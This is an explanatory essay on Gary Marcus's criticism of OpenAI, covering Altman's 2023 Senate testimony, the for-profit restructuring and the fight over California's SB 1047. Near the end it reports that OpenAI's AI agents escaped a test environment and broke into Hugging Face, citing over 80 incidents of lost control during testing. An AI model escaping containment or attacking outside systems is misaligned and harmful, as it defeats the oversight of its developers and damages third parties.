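# Gary Marcus on OpenAI's for-profit restructuring and policy lobbying

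## What Altman and Marcus told the Senate in May 2023

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to the United States Senate. He described OpenAI as controlled by a charity and asked Congress to regulate it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, testified beside Altman and believed him that day. OpenAI has since changed its corporate form and lobbied against AI laws, including SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Marcus argues that both moves contradict Altman's testimony.

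Marcus is an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University. TIME, which published his opening statement under the title *In the Rush to AI, We Can't Afford to Trust Big Tech*, noted that he has also founded two companies. For about a decade he wrote mainly about the technical weaknesses of AI systems. He told the senators that he turned to policy in February 2023, after Microsoft released a chatbot known as Sydney and kept it on the market even after it advised a journalist to get a divorce. TechCrunch reported that by the week of the hearing, a newsletter and a podcast had made him known well beyond universities.

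Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and was president of the startup investor Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and its GPT-4 model the following March. Between the two releases, Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, its third since 2019.

Altman and Marcus appeared before the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, along with Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Altman's testimony is available in his prepared statement, which OpenAI published as *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), and in the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He also sent written answers to senators' follow-up questions, *Questions for the Record* (2023), on 22 June. OpenAI's website also dates the prepared statement 22 June, but the statement's footnotes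 list web pages accessed on 14 and 15 May, which is consistent with it being written for the hearing.

### OpenAI's structure in 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes the system of nonprofit control that was still in place in September 2025. A charity, OpenAI, Inc., owned and controlled OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled the commercial business. Employees and investors, including Microsoft, had a financial interest in that business, but the charity's board governed it.

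The subsidiary was also a "capped-profit" company. OpenAI said it negotiated a limit on returns with each investor or employee in advance, and that anything above the limit went to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, such as payouts.

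In his prepared statement, Altman presented the arrangement to the senators as five provisions. The provisions refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

1. The principal entity was the nonprofit, a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code.
2. The for-profit operations were subject to profit caps and sat under a subsidiary that the nonprofit fully controlled.
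3. Each director had a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty of loyalty and care, to further the mission of safe and broadly beneficial AGI. The nonprofit's principal beneficiary was "humanity, not OpenAI investors".
4. A majority of the board was independent, and the independent directors held no equity in OpenAI.
5. Binding legal commitments capped the profit of investors and employees, and the nonprofit kept all the remaining value for the benefit of humanity.

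Altman added that Microsoft had no board seat and did not control OpenAI, and that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern".

Altman was describing the company as it stood, and he did not promise that the structure would last. He also did not say how high the caps were, so senators could not work out from his statement how much might be left over for the nonprofit. He did tell them that the structure "ensures that it remains focused on this long-term mission", which is a reason to trust the company only for as long as the structure lasts.

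Altman was briefer in his spoken opening remarks, saying, "We are governed by a nonprofit." Senator Cory Booker later asked him why, saying that OpenAI had "even capped the VC people" (venture capitalists). Altman replied that the founders had not known how much scale would matter but had wanted to build the technology "with humanity's best interests at heart". Booker cut in to ask whether OpenAI would ever turn to advertising to earn a return for its investors. Altman said he "wouldn't say never" but liked having subscriptions.

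In the best-known exchange about money, Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of it. "No. I'm paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI," Altman answered. "Really?" said Kennedy, and Altman confirmed it. Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent, and Altman said, "I'm doing this because I love it." People later disputed whether his answer about equity was complete.

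### Altman's advice on regulation

Altman's main proposal was licensing, which would require developers to get a government agency's permission to build or release AI models above some threshold. In his prepared statement, he wrote that the government "should consider a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". The "or" would allow registration alone, which only requires a developer to tell the government what it is doing, whereas a license can be refused. He put the proposal even more softly in his opening remarks, saying that the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements.

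Altman went further under questioning. Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where building a plant requires a licence, and asked whether AI tools should need one. "Yes. We've been calling for this," Altman said. He said he would be "enthusiastic" about a new agency, and agreed with Graham that taking a licence away "should be part of what an agency can do".

Kennedy then asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English. Altman gave three:

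- a new agency that licenses any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", can withdraw the licence and enforces safety standards;
- tests for dangerous capabilities that a model must pass before deployment, for example whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers;
- audits by independent experts, separate from both the company and the agency, of whether a model meets the standards.

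People tend to remember this part of Altman's testimony, and the transcript confirms it. However, he endorsed the new agency only aloud. It does not appear among the proposals in his prepared statement or in his June reply to Senator Dick Durbin, who had asked which regulations he supported. In that reply, Altman backed "the development of registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models, and compared licensing to the rules for air travel, drug manufacturing and banking. He also listed open questions, including how to define which models the requirements would cover and how to avoid burdening smaller firms unnecessarily.

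Altman also qualified his position during the hearing. When Senator Mazie Hirono said she could not picture a licensing scheme for so vast a technology, he told her that licensing was for the approach to AGI, which he thought might take a long time, and "not for what these models are capable of today". Senator Jon Ossoff wanted a legal definition of what the law would cover. Altman told him that a new law should not stop innovation by smaller companies, open-source developers (who publish their models for others to use and modify) or researchers working at a small scale. He thought they might still need some rules, but lighter ones. He said the easiest threshold to set would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, but he preferred one based on what the model can do.

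Pressed for examples, Altman suggested setting the threshold at models that could "persuade, manipulate, influence" people or help create new biological agents. The first example is hard to reconcile with his answer to Hirono. Earlier that morning he had told Senator Josh Hawley that the ability of "these models" to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns, with an election due the next year. If persuasion was the test, licensing might have applied to models already on sale or very close to it. Altman therefore committed himself to licensing in principle without settling which models it would cover, which makes it harder to judge whether a later bill was the kind of law he had asked for.

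Two other parts of Altman's advice are relevant to the later fights over legislation. When Senator Peter Welch asked about the dangers of a new agency, Altman said one risk was slowing American industry so much that China or another country pulled ahead. He said the regulatory pressure "should be on us" and on Google and the few others in the lead. In June, he told Durbin that AI companies, the businesses building on their models, and users should share legal responsibility according to what each controls. He wrote that overly strict rules could lead to censored products, while overly lax ones would let a company profit at society's expense.

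### Marcus's testimony

Marcus agreed with much of this. The Decoder's *An unlikely alliance* reported that Altman and Marcus, one of the field's best-known sceptics, both called for a new agency. The article overstates the witnesses' agreement by reporting that all three advocated licences. In the official transcript, Montgomery says she does not think a new agency is needed and concedes only that some tools might "potentially" require a licence. The article's quotations also do not follow the transcript's wording closely.

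Marcus first proposed to Kennedy a safety review before widespread deployment, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines can be sold in the United States. If a company wants to put something in front of 100 million people, he said, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it". He then proposed a "nimble monitoring agency" that would keep watching products after release and could recall them, and public funding for research into more trustworthy AI. Marcus's *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023), written that June, proposed that companies submit a safety case, an argument that a system is safe enough to release. Outside experts would examine it and could demand more data. Small deployments for research would need little more than simple registration.

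Both men wanted licences, outside scrutiny and lighter treatment for small projects, but they differed on what should trigger regulation. Altman favoured a test based on capability, which would apply mostly to future models, while Marcus favoured one based on the number of people exposed, which ChatGPT already met. Marcus also wanted every deployed generative AI system licensed and watermarked so that harms could be traced to the systems' makers, which would cover many more systems than Altman's proposal.

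Marcus argued for global coordination, warning that companies would struggle if every jurisdiction set its own policy, with Missouri and California, for example, having different rules. This was closer to the industry's later position than his current case might suggest. Altman spoke next and said he wanted to "echo support" for what Marcus had said. No senator asked either of them whether states should pass their own AI laws while Congress deliberated.

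Marcus criticized OpenAI in his opening statement, with Altman at the same table. He said the big technology companies' plan amounted to "Trust us", and he saw little reason to trust them: "The sums of money at stake are mindboggling. Missions drift." He quoted OpenAI's original aim of benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", then added, "Seven years later, they're largely beholden to Microsoft". He said the race between Microsoft and Google over AI search had made safety a lower priority, and that humanity had "taken a back seat".

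Altman's prepared statement contradicts this, calling OpenAI "an entirely independent company". He did not respond to the charge aloud. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because a company can be legally independent of an investor and still rely on it for money and computing power, and Altman's statement acknowledged that Microsoft supplied both. Marcus's argument was about incentives, and he offered no evidence at the hearing that Microsoft had dictated a decision at OpenAI.

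Marcus was harder on OpenAI than on Altman. He did press Altman once, telling Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, that Altman had not really answered a question about his worst fear. Altman then said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". But towards the end, after Altman had urged the senators to think about more capable systems, Marcus volunteered that Altman's "sincerity in talking about those fears is very apparent physically" to someone sitting next to him. Marcus was judging Altman's fears, not vouching for OpenAI's structure or for how the company would behave when faced with an actual bill. Blumenthal raised that last concern in closing the hearing. He said many industries tell Congress "we're all in favor of rules, but not those rules", although he too sensed that the willingness in the room was genuine.

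Marcus had by then returned to the question of ownership. He told Booker that even with a company like OpenAI "that is a nonprofit", and even granting that Altman's values had become clear that day, "other people can buy those companies and do what they like with them". Nonprofit control was supposed to prevent that. Marcus had thus publicly doubted whether it would hold sixteen months before the first reports, in September 2024, that OpenAI planned to restructure. OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, after what it describes in *Our structure* as nearly a year of dialogue with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

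## Marcus and OpenAI on the for-profit restructuring

Six months after the hearing, on Friday 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board used the power Altman had described to the senators and fired him. *OpenAI investors' race to reinstate Sam Altman* (Mollman, 2023) reported that by Sunday investors and employees were pressing for his return, and that Marcus wrote that he felt "sick to his stomach". "The tail thus appears to have wagged the dog," Marcus wrote, arguing that the directors, who had no money at stake, were there to protect the public, and that people who did have money at stake were pushing them out.

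Marcus did not claim that the board was right to fire Altman. The directors had given only vague reasons, and he thought the mission was in danger only "if there was any substance at all" to their concerns. He was alarmed that they could not enforce their decision, and he was right that they couldn't. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Earlier that year, Altman had told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me. I think that's important." During the crisis, he told investors that he wanted a new board and governance structure if he came back, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mollman cites.

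The nonprofit kept legal control throughout, so what Altman had told the Senate was still technically accurate. But the board's control had failed the first time it acted against the chief executive. Marcus blamed financial interests, though he did not try to separate them from other reasons employees may have had for wanting Altman back.

### Marcus's objections to the plan

News of a restructuring came in September 2024, and OpenAI set out its plan that December. Its for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. The PBC would run the business, and the nonprofit would no longer be in charge. The nonprofit would own shares in the PBC and spend the proceeds on charitable work in areas such as health and education.

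Marcus supported a California bill to stop the restructuring. Diane Papan, a Democratic member of the state Assembly, filed the bill, AB 501, on 24 March 2025. The bill did not name OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *California Bill Would Block OpenAI From For-Profit Conversion* (2025), it applied to "startup venture capital nonprofits" with at least $100 million in combined revenue over any five-year period. It would have barred them from converting into business corporations and from selling more than $100 million of their assets. Marcus signed a petition in support, as did the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun and the law professor Lawrence Lessig.

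On 3 April Papan rewrote the bill, without announcing it, so that it dealt only with aircraft liens, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Bill to Block OpenAI's For-Profit Move Gutted* (2025). In *Bill that would have blocked OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit*, Marcus repeated a rumour that Altman had phoned Papan just before the change, and he urged journalists to investigate. "They just can't stop," he wrote. "You have to smell lobbyists behind the scene," he said in an interview for KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*, published on 9 April.

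David Burruto, Papan's district director, gave KQED a different reason, saying the policy had proved complex and the office needed more time and resources to vet it and gather input. Both accounts could be true, since a complicated bill is easy to lobby against. Marcus's suspicion is reasonable but unproven, as he had only a rumour and the timing to go on. In the reply KQED printed, Burruto did not address whether OpenAI had contacted the office.

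In the same interview, Marcus said OpenAI had a long history of making promises unconnected to reality, and added, "I'm not sure they ever meant them." His example was regulation, which Altman had said he favoured before the company lobbied against it. Marcus did not compare what Altman had told the Senate about OpenAI's structure with the restructuring plan.

Others made the legal case against the plan. *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter of April 2025 to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, argued that the charity existed to keep the development of AGI under public-minded control, so no payment could compensate it for giving up that control. More than 50 labour and nonprofit groups in California told Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, that OpenAI was letting charitable assets be diverted for private profit. Bonta's office was already investigating. In December 2024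 one of his deputies had written to OpenAI, citing clauses in its articles of incorporation under which its assets were "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose".

Marcus did sign a later letter, which *Not For Private Gain* organised with two other groups and published on 4 August 2025. Encode (2025), an advocacy organisation, listed him among more than 100 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and nine former OpenAI employees. By then OpenAI had agreed that the nonprofit would stay in control, and the signatories asked seven questions about what that meant, including whether the mission would keep its legal priority, whether directors would have financial conflicts, whether the profit caps would survive and who would decide about commercialising AGI. Altman had answered each of these questions before the Senate in 2023.

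### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI mainly argued that it needed to restructure because building AI is expensive. In its December 2024 plan, which KQED quotes, the company wrote that it had to become "an enduring company" and that ordinary shares would let it raise capital "with conventional terms like others in this space". SoftBank had promised it tens of billions of dollars on condition that it converted. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford professor of law and business, told LAist that nonprofit status had also made it hard to pay employees in equity, which is how technology companies usually compete for staff.

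OpenAI (2025) connected this to its mission in a letter to Bonta on 15 May. The company wrote that its founders had chosen a charity because they thought it was the best vehicle for making AGI benefit everyone, and that it had since changed its structure to pursue that goal against rivals "focused on private gain". If a charity cannot afford to stay at the frontier, AGI will be built by companies with no charity above them. That is a serious argument for anyone who thinks OpenAI's original purpose was worthwhile.

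On 5 May, ten days before the letter, OpenAI gave up the most disputed part of its plan. After talks with the two attorneys general and with civic leaders, it announced that the nonprofit would continue to control the business. It still planned to end the profit caps. Altman said the caps had made sense when a single company looked likely to dominate AGI, but no longer did now that there were many strong competitors.

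That explanation is only partly convincing. If competition keeps OpenAI's profits within normal bounds, the caps will never take effect and investors lose little by accepting them. Investors who wanted the caps removed presumably thought they might take effect one day. OpenAI can reply that an unusual structure puts investors off whatever its limits are, and its later fundraising is consistent with this. Tom's Hardware reported that in March 2026 the company closed a $122 billion round at a valuation of $852 billion, though this doesn't show how much it could have raised under the old structure.

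Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, has defended the PBC form itself, arguing that it is no worse governed than a nonprofit. Anthropic and xAI, two of OpenAI's main rivals, also set themselves up as PBCs. The events of November 2023 give Ball's argument some support, since OpenAI's nonprofit board lost despite having every formal power it needed.

The two forms differ in who can enforce the purpose. Attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, only shareholders above a minimum stake can sue a PBC's directors for neglecting its public purpose, and they are unlikely to complain that the company put profit first. The comparison with Anthropic and xAI also leaves out that OpenAI began as a charity, while the other two did not and so had no charitable assets to protect.

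### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reported that Microsoft received 27%. Employees and other investors held the rest.

The restructuring replaced capped profits with ordinary shares, which changed what the nonprofit stood to gain. OpenAI had announced in 2019 that its first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. An investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive up to $1 billion. Under this arrangement, the nonprofit would have received an enormous sum if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history, but much less if it was merely very successful. The nonprofit's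 26% stake has value in either case, and is worth about $220 billion at the March 2026 valuation, before any dilution by new shares. However, most of the wealth now goes to other shareholders in the extreme case that the caps were designed for. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to further shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which gives back part of what it lost.

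The Foundation's control does not depend on the size of its stake. Under the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed the day before completion, it holds a special class of stock, Class N, that gives its board the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors. The board can also remove directors, but the memorandum does not describe that power as "sole", so other shareholders may also have it. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or create new shares that can vote on directors. Bartlett told LAist that such oversight was unusual for a minority owner.

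The safety terms are stricter than the usual rules for a PBC. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board and may attend the company's board meetings as an observer, but he cannot be a company director.

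OpenAI also agreed to keep its headquarters in California, to publish a report on its mission at least once a year and to send senior staff to meet Bonta's office every quarter. The Foundation can still give up its special shares if its board decides to. The Foundation must notify the attorney general 21 days before consenting to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or the loss of its sole right to appoint directors. This notice gives the attorney general time to go to court but not the power to veto the decision.

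In return, Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, provided that what OpenAI had told his office was accurate and complete. He said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions followed a year-and-a-half investigation and would ensure that "charitable assets are used for their intended purpose". Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, signed a separate agreement. Marc Toberoff, the lawyer for OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk, who was suing the company, called it "a hastily arranged deal".

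### Testing the five provisions

The table compares the five provisions in Altman's 2023 statement with the plan of December 2024 and with the final terms.

| What Altman described in 2023 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The principal entity is a public charity | Weakened: the charity would survive as a shareholder and grant-maker | Kept: the Foundation sits above the company, though it owns only about a quarter of it |
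| 2. The charity fully controls a for-profit arm with capped profits | Dropped: the PBC would run the business, with no caps | Weakened: the Foundation appoints the company's directors, but the caps are gone |
| 3. Directors owe their duty to the mission, with humanity as the main beneficiary | Weakened: the PBC's directors would balance the mission against other interests | Weakened: the company's directors strike the same balance, except on safety and security, where only the mission counts |
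| 4. Most directors are independent, and the independent ones hold no equity | Unclear: OpenAI announced no such rule for the PBC's board | Weakened: most of the company's directors must be independent, but the California terms include no ban on equity |
| 5. Binding caps limit investors' profit, and the charity keeps the rest | Dropped: ordinary shares | Dropped: ordinary shares, including for the Foundation |

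Some of these marks are debatable. A defender of OpenAI could say that control was the main point of the second provision and that the company kept it. A critic could mark down the first because nearly everyone on the Foundation's board also sits on the company's. The fifth is clear because the caps no longer exist.

Altman had also told the senators that AGI was reserved for the nonprofit to govern. Under the agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft announced alongside the restructuring, Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models built after AGI. Much of Altman's written statement would therefore no longer have been true in November 2025, though his spoken line, "We are governed by a nonprofit", still would have been.

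OpenAI deserves only part of the credit for what survived of nonprofit control. Its December 2024 plan, released about nineteen months after the hearing, would have ended that control. OpenAI changed course after the attorneys general and many critics, including Marcus, objected or asked questions.

In his 2023 testimony, Altman described OpenAI's structure but did not promise to keep it. An accurate description of the company in 2023 does not become false because the company is different in 2025. On that strict reading, the change Marcus can point to does not contradict the testimony.

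The strict reading is too generous to Altman, however. He offered the structure as a reason to trust OpenAI and called the limits on profit legally binding. A senator would reasonably have taken this to mean that OpenAI could not lift the limits when it wanted more money. In fact the caps were terms agreed between OpenAI and its investors, and the two sides could agree to change them. Altman did not mention this. He had not promised to keep the structure forever, but OpenAI owed an explanation for changing it. It gave one publicly, months ahead, but it can no longer claim the trust that the old structure earned.

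OpenAI made a firmer promise in its articles of incorporation, which irrevocably dedicated its assets to charity. That promise is enforceable regardless of what Altman said in Washington. The officials responsible for enforcing it looked at the final terms and chose not to object.

### The Musk trial and California's lawsuit

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and others of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves. After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person jury rejected his claims on 18 May 2026. Its reason was that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing, and it did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (Ars Technica, 2026) reported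 that the jurors found Musk had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*).

The trial produced evidence that critics used. In Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), published during the trial, a group of California civic organisations asked Bonta to reopen his agreement. They cited text messages between Altman and Microsoft executives, which they said raised the question of whether Microsoft had hand-picked OpenAI's board. They also wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before the public share sale that OpenAI was preparing.

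The two-tier structure was still in place in November 2026, although the boards had changed. California's terms gave the Foundation a year to have at least one director besides Kolter who was not also on the company's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, published that October, counts two such directors out of eleven. It accepts that OpenAI met the minimum requirement but argues that a board with so much overlap cannot put the mission first. The other nine must pursue the mission as directors of the Foundation but weigh it against shareholders' interests as directors of the company.

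On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company over a cyberattack in July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, not on a claim that OpenAI broke the 2025 memorandum, which Bonta does not mention in his introduction to the case. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists the remedies he wants, none of which would undo the restructuring: court orders to stop the alleged practices, civil penalties, restitution and the surrender of profits.

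Some of the allegations relate to what OpenAI agreed to in 2025. Bonta accuses the company of putting growth ahead of safety, even though its directors had accepted a duty to consider only the mission on safety matters. He also says that OpenAI refused to give his office detailed information about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, although it had promised in the memorandum to give the office timely information about its operations. OpenAI disputes his account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that the company had responded to the attack with an "extensive and transparent effort" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

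## Marcus and OpenAI on California's SB 1047

Bonta's 2026 lawsuit rests on general state laws. Two years earlier, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have given his office specific powers over the developers of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, had introduced the bill in February 2024. OpenAI opposed it, and Marcus supported it to the end even though he thought the final version was weak.

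### What the bill required

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also applied to companies that adapted such a model using at least 3 × 10^25 calculations and more than $10 million. A state agency could change the computing thresholds from 2027, but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation.

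The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", including mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from serious crimes that a model carried out with little human oversight.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish a redacted version and give the attorney general the full one on request. The shutdown requirement covered only copies under the developer's control, not copies of an open model that other people had downloaded.

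The bill required the developer to test the model before release and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026 an outside auditor would check the developer's compliance every year. The developer also had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, and could not silence or punish employees who took safety concerns to state officials.

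The bill required developers to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, on top of any damages.

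The bill had been stricter until 15 August 2024, when an Assembly committee passed it with a set of amendments from Wiener. Marcus, in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, quoted a list of the losses by the technology ethicist Carissa Véliz:

- The attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe.
- The bill no longer created a new state agency to monitor compliance.
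- Companies no longer had to certify their safety testing under penalty of perjury.
- Developers no longer had to give "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause harm, only to take reasonable care.

The first two items overstate the change. The amended bill removed most penalties for violations that had not yet done harm, but the attorney general could still ask a court to stop a violation. It also created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside an existing agency, with power to approve the rules on thresholds and audits.

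The Center for AI Safety, whose affiliated fund co-sponsored the bill, said in *AI Safety Newsletter #40* that several of the changes matched requests from Anthropic. In a letter to the committee's chair, Anthropic had asked for narrower enforcement before harm occurred, no new agency and no references to perjury. It also wanted to remove a requirement that cloud computing companies identify their largest customers, but Wiener kept it.

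### Marcus's qualified support

Marcus had defended the bill before the amendments. In early August, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in Fortune that the bill would stifle innovation and hurt small developers. Marcus replied in an open letter, *Dear Fei-Fei*, that companies able to spend $100 million on training a model were "not exactly 'little-tech'". He also objected that Li said she favoured governing AI but proposed nothing concrete to prevent mass casualties or large cyberattacks. He backed SB 1047 because he saw no other serious proposal, and said he would welcome alternatives.

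The amendments disappointed Marcus. He overstated their effect in claiming that the bill could now be used only "after something really bad happens", because court orders were still available. His worry about the new standard of care is harder to dismiss. He feared that companies worth billions would make "mincemeat" of it in years of litigation, or would accept the risk and leave the consequences to their lawyers. He also thought the bill was too narrow, because it did little about misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes or lost jobs, and he feared that legislators would pass it and consider AI dealt with.

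Marcus still wanted Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047, partly for its deterrent effect. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, had told him that AI developers already owed a duty of reasonable care under existing law, but that the law could not deter people who did not know it applied to them. Marcus also valued the bill's protection for whistleblowers. Above all, he thought a defeat would convince everyone that the big technology companies always win, and would hurt later state and federal efforts.

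Marcus thought California should act first, and he called for federal legislation to follow. He warned that "a messy state-by-state patchwork" could stifle AI development, much as he had told the Senate in 2023. OpenAI made the same point within days, but treated it as a reason for California not to act.

Marcus was already criticizing OpenAI that month. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, quoted him on 9 August as saying that "giant, privately held AI startups" could not be trusted to govern themselves. In the essay on the amended bill, he wrote that Altman had told the Senate he strongly favoured regulation while "behind the scenes his team fought to water down the EU AI Act". He also named OpenAI as a company that had made big promises about safety research and not kept them.

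However, the essay responds to the amendments of 15 August and does not mention OpenAI's 21 August letter opposing the bill. Marcus wrote that most of the big technology companies had joined a lobbying organisation that fought SB 1047, but he did not single out OpenAI. His evidence against Altman at that point came from Brussels rather than Sacramento. He was not alone in suspecting the industry of hypocrisy. Lovely (2024) had already argued in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, which Marcus cited, that AI's leaders wanted regulation only until someone tried to regulate them.

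### OpenAI's letter and the replies

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, set out the company's objections in a letter to Wiener (OpenAI, 2024). Kwon wrote that the company supported the aim of developing and deploying frontier models safely, but that the federal government should regulate them. He compared AI to the telephone and the internet, which the United States regulates mainly at the federal level.

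Kwon's most specific argument was about national security. He warned that states would compete for a small pool of specialists with the federal agencies that have the expertise on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. He also argued that a patchwork of state laws would weaken America's position against China, and that SB 1047 would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. He cited two California Democrats in Congress who opposed the bill, Zoe Lofgren and Nancy Pelosi. But he accepted a role for states on narrower matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, and that same month OpenAI backed AB 3211, a California bill on labelling AI-generated content.

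Wiener replied the same day. PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* reported his complaint that the letter did not criticize "a single provision of the bill". That is nearly true, since Kwon objected to state bodies enforcing the safety protocols but did not identify any duty on developers that he considered unreasonable. Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter but doubted that it would. He added that a company could not escape the law by leaving California, since it applied to anyone doing business in the state.

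The sharpest reply came a day or two later from William Saunders, who had been on OpenAI's technical staff, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had been on its policy staff. Both had recently resigned. Their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024) made the charge of contradiction more directly than Marcus had: "Now, when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it." They wrote that OpenAI had made departing employees give up the right to criticize it or risk losing millions of dollars in equity, so they had a direct interest in the bill's whistleblower protections. They also accused the company of releasing GPT-4 in India in breach of its own safety procedures.

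Saunders and Kokotajlo argued that OpenAI had already accepted most of the bill's requirements in voluntary commitments to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. The bill would have made those commitments enforceable. They also contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had asked for specific changes, obtained some of them and concluded that the bill was probably beneficial on balance, with a "feasible compliance burden". Anthropic faced much the same costs as OpenAI, so its assessment is evidence against the claim that the bill would have seriously damaged such companies, but not against the objection that such regulation should be left to the federal government.

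### Comparing the bill with Altman's advice

Altman had recommended three things to Senator Kennedy: a licensing agency, tests of dangerous capabilities before release, and independent audits. SB 1047 included no licensing. Even before the August amendments, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) described the bill as "the bare minimum" and pointed out that no company would need a government agency's permission to train or release a model. The Board of Frontier Models could approve regulations and guidance but could not grant or revoke licences.

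The bill came closer to Altman's advice on testing, but he had wanted tests that a model must pass, while the bill would have had developers design their own tests and judge the results. The bill's audits were also weaker than those he had proposed. He wanted outside experts to check whether the model itself met the standards, while the bill's auditors would have checked whether the company had met its obligations.

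The bill's choice of which models to cover also matched much of what Altman had said. SB 1047 used computing power, which he had called the easiest threshold to set, and cost, which left out the smaller developers he had wanted to treat more lightly. It also required the state agency to update the computing thresholds to capture models posing a significant risk, which brought the bill closer to the capability test he preferred. The bill's list of critical harms covered one of his examples of a capability that should trigger licensing, helping to create new biological agents, but not the other, persuading and manipulating people.

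In one respect, SB 1047 might have been harder on OpenAI than a licence. A licensed company knows in advance that it may go ahead, but under SB 1047 a developer could follow its own safety plan, release a model, and still be sued and found not to have taken reasonable care. A company could sincerely prefer strict licensing to that uncertainty. But Kwon did not make this argument, and if Ramakrishnan was right that developers already owed the same duty, the bill would have added little new liability.

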